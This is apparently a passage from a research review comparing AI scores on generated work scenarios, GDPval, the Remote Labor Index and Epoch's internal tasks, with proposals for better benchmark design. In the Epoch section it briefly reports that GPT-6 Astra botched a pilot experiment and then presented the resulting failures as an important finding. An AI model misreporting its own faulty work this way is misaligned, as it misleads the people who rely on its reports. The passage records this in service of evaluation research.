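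All four models identified 84% to 88% of the problems, usually within a week, but their skill scores ranged from 0.62 to −0.23. The two models that did worse than the simple rule identified problems slightly faster than the others, but they often spent more on avoiding shortages than the shortages would have cost. The four models would have scored practically the same on a written test of diagnosis alone.

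Knowledge and action still appear to be related in AI systems. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, asked 18 systems factual questions about an agent's situation, such as whether its last action had succeeded, and separately asked for the next action. The reasoning model GPT-6.1 chose a correct action in 89.5% of situations when it had all the facts right and in 70.1% when it didn't. In their figures, the rank correlation across systems between reading the facts correctly and acting correctly is 0.78, excluding three systems that scored very low, largely because of input limits. That link is strong, but reading facts is simpler than describing good work, and more capable systems tend to do better at both reading facts and acting.

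The different results may be due to range restriction, an effect known from hiring research in which a correlation shrinks when the candidates are very similar. The 15 systems ranged from 60% to 94% in reading the facts, while the four stock managers differed by only four percentage points in diagnosis. Written scenarios may therefore separate weak models from strong ones but not predict which of several strong models works best.

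The link may also become stronger as models improve. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) tested whether models use an external tool when they know they need one. In one setting, cases where a Qwen model without reasoning knew it needed the tool but didn't use it exceeded the reverse by 43 percentage points. For the version with reasoning, the difference was only 2 points. The models in *SEAM* also reasoned but still acted against their judgement, so reasoning helps with only some kinds of failure.

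The validity figures for people therefore can't be applied to AI. Even for people, the figures help an employer choose between applicants but don't show what share of the job an applicant can do.

The problem is smaller for work samples, which ask for the product itself. If a model writes a roster, a grader can check the roster and doesn't have to assume that a model that describes rosters well can also write them. Researchers should therefore report results for work samples separately from results for scenarios that ask for a plan or an explanation.

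### Which practices carry over

The methods for choosing and reviewing items don't depend on who takes the test, since they concern how well the items represent the job. Researchers could adopt several of them at little cost:

- **Sample by importance and frequency.** O*NET's ratings could determine how many scenarios each task gets, instead of six for every task.
- **Start from real incidents.** Interviews like those with the flight attendants would supply them.
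- **Test the items on people.** If experienced workers do no better on a scenario than beginners, it probably doesn't measure skill at the job.
- **Have several experts rate each item.** In the MIT survey, usually one worker decided whether a scenario was realistic.

The ratings of the 200 ChatGPT-5 items show why one judge isn't enough. The seven experts' average rating of overall quality had a reliability of 0.65. By the standard formula for adding or removing raters, a single expert's rating would have a reliability of 0.65 ÷ (7 − 6 × 0.65), or about 0.21. Workers might agree more about whether a scenario is realistic than psychologists do about the quality of a personality item.

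Collecting seven ratings for each of the 69,216 scenarios would be expensive. A random sample of 500 would need 3,500 ratings, less than 6% of the number the MIT team has already collected for answers. That sample would be enough to estimate what share of the scenarios experts consider essential to the task, and how often they disagree.

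## Scenario scores compared with performance on real work

Comparing AI results on scenarios with results on assignments from real work is the nearest equivalent to checking a hiring test against later job performance. Two well-known tests that use such assignments gave very different results in autumn 2025. The best model matched or beat experienced professionals in nearly half of the comparisons on GDPval, while the best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects on the Remote Labor Index.

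### Tasks built from professionals' own work

For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals who had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 years on average. They selected fewer than one in ten applicants. Each task has a request and a finished product, both based on the expert's own work. About two-thirds of the tasks include reference files, such as spreadsheets, drawings or recordings, and some include dozens.

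Other experts reviewed each task at least three times, and five times on average. A reviewer from the same occupation had to confirm that the task was representative and that a colleague could complete it with the material provided. This is a much stronger check than a single worker's judgment in the MIT survey, but it limits how much of an occupation the test can cover. The 220 tasks that OpenAI has published involve 208 of 1,470 O*NET task statements, or 14%, while the MIT results cover 6,648 statements.

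Experts compared models' products on these 220 tasks with professionals' products, without being told which was which. Some experts may have recognised the AI's work anyway, since Grok 4 occasionally referred to itself by name. A comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the professional's or better. All the models in this first round are now out of date.

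A model's product can lose such a comparison and still be good enough for an employer to use. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate the GPT-5 products that had lost. About 29% of these ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert disagreed with the first grader and preferred the model's product. The remaining 48% or so were "acceptable but subpar". GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so roughly 82% of its products were at least acceptable (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.71). GDPval's main score therefore sets a higher standard than the MIT survey, in which workers rated 60% of answers usable without edits.

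### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork. The freelancers sold the researchers samples of their past work, each with the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. In one project, a jeweller's client wanted a 3D model of an existing engagement ring with a differently cut stone, plus realistic images of it in two kinds of gold.

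Evaluators compare the AI's product with the freelancer's. The AI's product passes if it meets the brief as well as the freelancer's did and a reasonable client would accept it. The researchers first tried detailed lists of criteria, but found that a product could meet them all and still look unprofessional.

The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but this is weak evidence of reliability when nearly every product fails. Two evaluators who each accepted 3% of the products at random would also agree 94% of the time. Agreement will be more informative now that far more products pass.

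In July 2026, the best score was 15.8%, for Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. By November, it was 41.3%, for Claude Fable 5.2, compared with 21.3% for Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026). The best result rose from 6 to 99 of 240 projects in about a year.

Better software around the models explains part of the rise. For the July results, each model worked on a virtual desktop with more than 30 professional programs and had up to 24 hours per project. A second agent reviewed the work as a demanding client would, and the model then revised it. Without results for the older models in the same setup, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models themselves.

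Even so, the leading score on the Remote Labor Index rose much faster than success in the MIT survey, by about 3.3 in a year compared with 0.41 per year on the log-odds scale that Mertens and colleagues used for their forecast. The survey's models are older, so the periods barely overlap. But a slow rise in workers' ratings of written answers doesn't rule out a fast rise in completed projects.

People still have to judge the work. The Center for AI Safety built a model judge and calibrated it on older models, whose combined pass rate was 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 17.9% and Opus 4.8 18.8%, while human evaluators had given them 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90. One reason for the inflated scores is that a judge has to operate professional software to find some faults. In a bathroom design project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to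 make a convincing picture, but the 3D model it was meant to show was crude and untextured, which a judge could not tell from the picture alone.

### Why the first results were so far apart

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Professionals adapt their own work | Freelancers sell past projects |
| Median time for a person | 4 hours | 11.5 hours |
| Common products | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, graphics, floor plans, videos |
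| The AI's work passes if | Experts rate it at least as good as a professional's | It is as good as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it |
| Best score, autumn 2025 | 47.6% | 2.5% |

The projects in the Remote Labor Index are longer, but length is a weak explanation for the difference in scores. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, the newer models' success rates stayed level or rose slightly with length. These models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding or digital art work that would take a person hours.

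One possible reason for the flat curve in the MIT survey was that models wrote only outlines of long tasks. The Remote Labor Index requires finished products and its curve is also flat, so outlines can't be the only reason. Mixing many kinds of work may hide an effect of length within each kind, but the index's 240 projects are spread over 23 categories, and about ten per category is too few to check this.

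The acceptance standard also explains little of the gap, because both tests require work at least as good as a professional's. GDPval's graders are less consistent, and random disagreement pulls scores towards 50%. If each grader picks the wrong product with the same probability, GDPval's agreement rate of 71% implies that graders are wrong about 18% of the time. Errors at that rate would give a model that never matched the professional a score of about 18%, but correcting for them lowers Claude's 47.6% only to about 46%.

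The difference in scores is most likely due to the choice of work. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as a test of activities common to many professions, such as writing, web search and administration, which models already did well. Their own test includes architecture, animation and audio production, for which an agent has to use specialist software and check how the result looks or sounds.

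The researchers also excluded some work that suits AI, such as back-end software development, because evaluators could not easily assess it on the project's website. Of Upwork's 64 categories of work, 43 met the researchers' criteria and 23 appear in the final set, so even a test made up entirely of real projects can misrepresent the market they come from.

The kind of product a generated scenario asks for matters more than the length of the task. A scenario for an architect can ask for a written description of a floor plan, which a model may do well long before it can draw one. The test then covers architecture but leaves out the drawings that clients pay for.

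### What a self-contained scenario leaves out

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are closer to real work than a 150-word scenario, but both also give the model a complete brief and require a finished product without discussion. The table lists five parts of real work that self-contained scenarios leave out, with a measured effect for each. The figures for finding information and for other people come from the studies *From Evidence to Action* and *Lost in Simulation*, and the others come from GDPval.

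| Part of the work | What the scenario does instead | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Finding information | Supplies the facts | Agents judged 95–99% of cases correctly when given the evidence, but completed 28–52% when they had to find it and act |
| Making sense of an unclear request | Spells out what to deliver | GPT-5 did worse with shortened instructions |
| Using files and software | Accepts plain text | Instructions to check the files' formatting and correctness raised GPT-5's win rate by 5 points |
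| Dealing with other people | Leaves them out or simulates them | Success varied by up to 9 points depending on which model played the customer |
| Later use of the product | Ends with a grade | Review and rework reduced GPT-5's speed advantage from a factor of 90 to 1.12 |

These effects come from different models and tasks, so they can't be added together to get a total correction. The figure for other people measures only how much the simulation matters, since no real customers took part in that comparison.

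For the experiment on unclear requests, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length on average. They removed details such as where to find data in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5's scores fell, and it often failed to work out the missing information. Part of the drop may come from the grading method, if graders compared GPT-5's work with work professionals had produced from the full instructions.

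Experts had rated 89% of the original GDPval instructions as about as clear and detailed as real ones. But the researchers acknowledge that workers often have to put effort into finding out what the task is. The experts were judging written requests, and someone may have spent a morning asking questions before a real request became that clear. Workers who approve a generated scenario as realistic may also overlook this effort.

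Including files in test tasks can change which model scores highest. GPT-5 did better than Claude Opus 4.1 on tasks that needed only text, while Claude did better on PDFs, spreadsheets and slides and came first overall. A text-only test would probably have put GPT-5 ahead, although the text tasks also came from a somewhat different mix of occupations. Over half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, a fault that can't occur in a plain-text answer. Telling GPT-5 to check its files removed the squares but only reduced the share of its PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%.

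The effect of later use comes from a calculation, not from observing a workplace. Suppose that a professional has a model do a task, reviews the product, and redoes the task from scratch if the product isn't good enough. The expected time is

T = M + R + (1 − w) × H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the time for the review, w is the share of products that are good enough and H is the time a professional needs without AI. For GPT-5 on GDPval, H is 404 minutes, R is 109, M is about 4.5 and w is 0.39. This gives 360 minutes, a saving of 11%. The saving disappears if w falls below (M + R) ÷ H, or 28%. With GPT-4o, which had a win rate of 12.5%, the professional would have been faster alone.

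This calculation is pessimistic in assuming that the professional redoes every product that lost the comparison, including the acceptable ones. But it also leaves out the harm from mistakes that the review misses, which makes it too optimistic about those cases. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing products as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis or recommended fraud.

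### A test at one employer

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 of its own work tasks in October 2026. The tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. The models had to gather context and use tools, and Epoch held their work to the standards it has for its employees.

In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. Yet Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task if an employee had submitted it. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that called for judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned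 nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

Newer models have not changed the conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met Epoch's employee standard in November. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of general AI capability.

A score based on the share of criteria met can be high even if almost none of the answers are acceptable. If a task had ten independent criteria and a model met each one 65% of the time, it would meet all ten only 1.3% of the time (0.65¹⁰). To complete half of such tasks, it would have to meet each criterion 93% of the time. Real criteria aren't independent, and some matter more than others, but the example shows why the share of criteria met can't be compared with the share of tasks completed. Researchers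 who grade generated scenarios by a list of criteria should also report how many answers met all the essential ones.

Epoch's test has its own selection effect because tasks are removed once AI can do them well. Hong, Burnham and Bye removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates this step. Removing such tasks keeps the test challenging, but it means the test can't measure what share of Epoch's work AI can do. With 11 tasks from one research group, the results also can't represent office work in general. They are valuable because the people who judge the product would have had to use it.

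### Limiting the claim to the work tested

If a test leaves out parts of the work, its authors can at least state which parts. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose three steps for this:

1. Name the work activity that the test represents, such as inspection. "Healthcare" is too broad a label because it covers many activities, and "summarising" is too narrow because it is only a part of one.
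2. Describe the setting. This includes the materials and tools the model receives, its role and what it may decide, and the stage of the work, such as a first draft or a final check.
3. Score the product that the next person would receive. For a revised document, this includes whether a reviewer can trace the changes and their sources, as well as the new wording.

To name the activities, Hua and colleagues grouped 12,464 O*NET task statements from occupations that need at least moderate preparation. They left out manual, performing and routine clerical tasks. An expert panel helped reduce the groups to 18.

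| Work activity | Task statements | Work activity | Task statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | Coordination | 603 |
| Administration | 1,517 | Creative production | 543 |
| Design | 992 | Fabrication | 505 |
| Inspection | 963 | Appraisal | 453 |
| Troubleshooting | 902 | Advising | 403 |
| Record-keeping | 882 | Investigation | 377 |
| Teaching | 814 | Emergency response | 212 |
| Carrying out procedures | 735 | Self-study | 186 |
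| Representation | 615 | Rule enforcement | 30 |

The numbers are based on statements, not hours of work. Teaching, representation, coordination, advising, emergency response and rule enforcement make up 21% of the statements and nearly always involve other people. A text scenario can cover these activities only by replacing the interaction with a plan or a single message, as the tutoring scenario did.

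Applying the three steps to the hotel roster identifies the activity as coordination. In the test setting, the model has a complete list of constraints but no tools and no contact with staff. The scored product is a plain-text roster that nobody has tried to follow. A good score therefore supports the claim that the model can write a plausible roster from complete information, but not that it can manage a hotel's staffing.

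Hua and colleagues apply the same steps to one of GDPval's published tasks, in which the model creates a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants. They classify the task mainly as inspection and design, and conclude that the score supports a claim that the model can produce a specified compliance document, but not that it can administer grants. They credit GDPval with being fairly open about its simplifications. In their view, though, the score still reflects the quality of the document and not its use at work, because no grant office reviews, approves or files it. They add that five published tasks are too few to support claims about a whole occupation.

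That judgement is fair, but it rests on one task, and Hua and colleagues don't offer it as an assessment of all 1,320. A reporting framework makes exaggerated claims easier to recognise, but it can't show whether a score predicts performance at work.

### Which occupations the tests cover

Tests of AI agents cover some occupations far better than others. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* matches 29 benchmarks to tasks in O*NET. The benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks (4.9%), and only 208 of 923 occupations have a task with at least five test items. In the computer and mathematical group, 29 of 36 occupations have such a task, compared with 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners and 9 of 62 in education and libraries.

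Mercor supplies AI developers with experts who write such tests, so it benefits from drawing attention to gaps. It also counts only public agent benchmarks that models haven't yet mastered, which lowers the totals. Neither point explains why computing is so far ahead. That is probably because software work is easier to test, since its materials are already digital and a program can check many of the results.

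Generated scenarios could fill these gaps with little effort, but where no other test exists, researchers have nothing to check them against. They could compare generated and real programming tasks fairly soon, but any correction they found might not apply to nursing or teaching.

Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or by O*NET's categories. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design, biology and law. This is a sensible way to compare expensive models, but it can't be used to estimate how much of an occupation's work AI can do, because the researchers chose the fields for their value to AI users.

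Records of how people use AI are another source of real tasks. The Anthropic Economic Index, for instance, matches conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. In such records, people leave out details and change their minds, which tends to happen less in requests written by a generator model. Hua and colleagues suggest using these records to find combinations of tasks that O*NET doesn't yet list.

But people mostly bring an AI system the tasks they expect it to help with. They may keep confidential work out of it, and they rarely ask for help with something that takes longer to explain than to do. A test drawn from these conversations would contain too many tasks that suit AI, as GPT-4's screen did in the MIT study. Conversations also seldom show whether anyone used the answer. Usage records are more useful for making generated requests sound real than for deciding how many scenarios each task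 should have.

### Comparing generated, expert-written and real tasks directly

GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and the MIT survey differ in their tasks, models and judges, so comparing their scores can't show how much using invented scenarios affects the results. *ORQA*'s high correlation with GDPval doesn't show this either, because it concerns only how the models rank. A direct comparison would keep the task statements, models and judges the same and change only where the tasks come from.

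Researchers could start with 50 task statements from a few occupations and collect four sets of tasks for them:

| Set | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Generated | A language model writes scenarios from the task statements |
| Expert-written | Professionals write self-contained tasks based on their own work |
| Real | Researchers draw a random sample of the assignments that employees received in a given month, with the original messages and files |
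| Real but condensed | An editor rewrites each of these assignments as a self-contained scenario of 150 words |

The real assignments need to be sampled at random because employees would probably pick tidy ones that are easy to explain, as freelancers may have done when they sold their past work to the Remote Labor Index. The researchers would also have to assign O*NET statements to the real tasks. Mazeika and colleagues used Upwork's categories because they found O*NET less suited to freelance projects, so some assignments will match several statements or none.

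With the condensed set, researchers can separate two causes of the gap between real and generated scores. The difference between scores on the real assignments and their condensed versions measures the effect of removing files, people and unclear requests. The difference between scores on the condensed and generated scenarios measures the effect of having a model invent the situation. Suppose a model succeeds on 40% of the real assignments, 65% of the condensed ones and 70% of the generated ones. Missing context would then account for 25 of the 30 points, and invention for only five. In that case, better prompts for the generator model would hardly help, and researchers would do better to add files, tools and people to the scenarios.

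The same workers should judge whether they could use each product in all four sets without edits. They can't be completely blind to whether an assignment is real, since real ones come with a folder of files, but they needn't know whether a person or a model did the work. Experienced workers should produce some of the products. If those workers also succeed less often on the real assignments, the real assignments are harder, and the lower score isn't a weakness specific to AI.

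The study would need about 385 graded products per set to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 50%, or somewhat more because products for the same task tend to get similar grades. The MIT survey already has nearly 40 times as many ratings as four such sets would need, though judging work with many files takes much longer than rating a 700-word answer. Getting access to confidential assignments is probably a greater obstacle than the amount of grading. An organisation could avoid that obstacle by running the comparison on its own work, as Epoch did with its 11 tasks.
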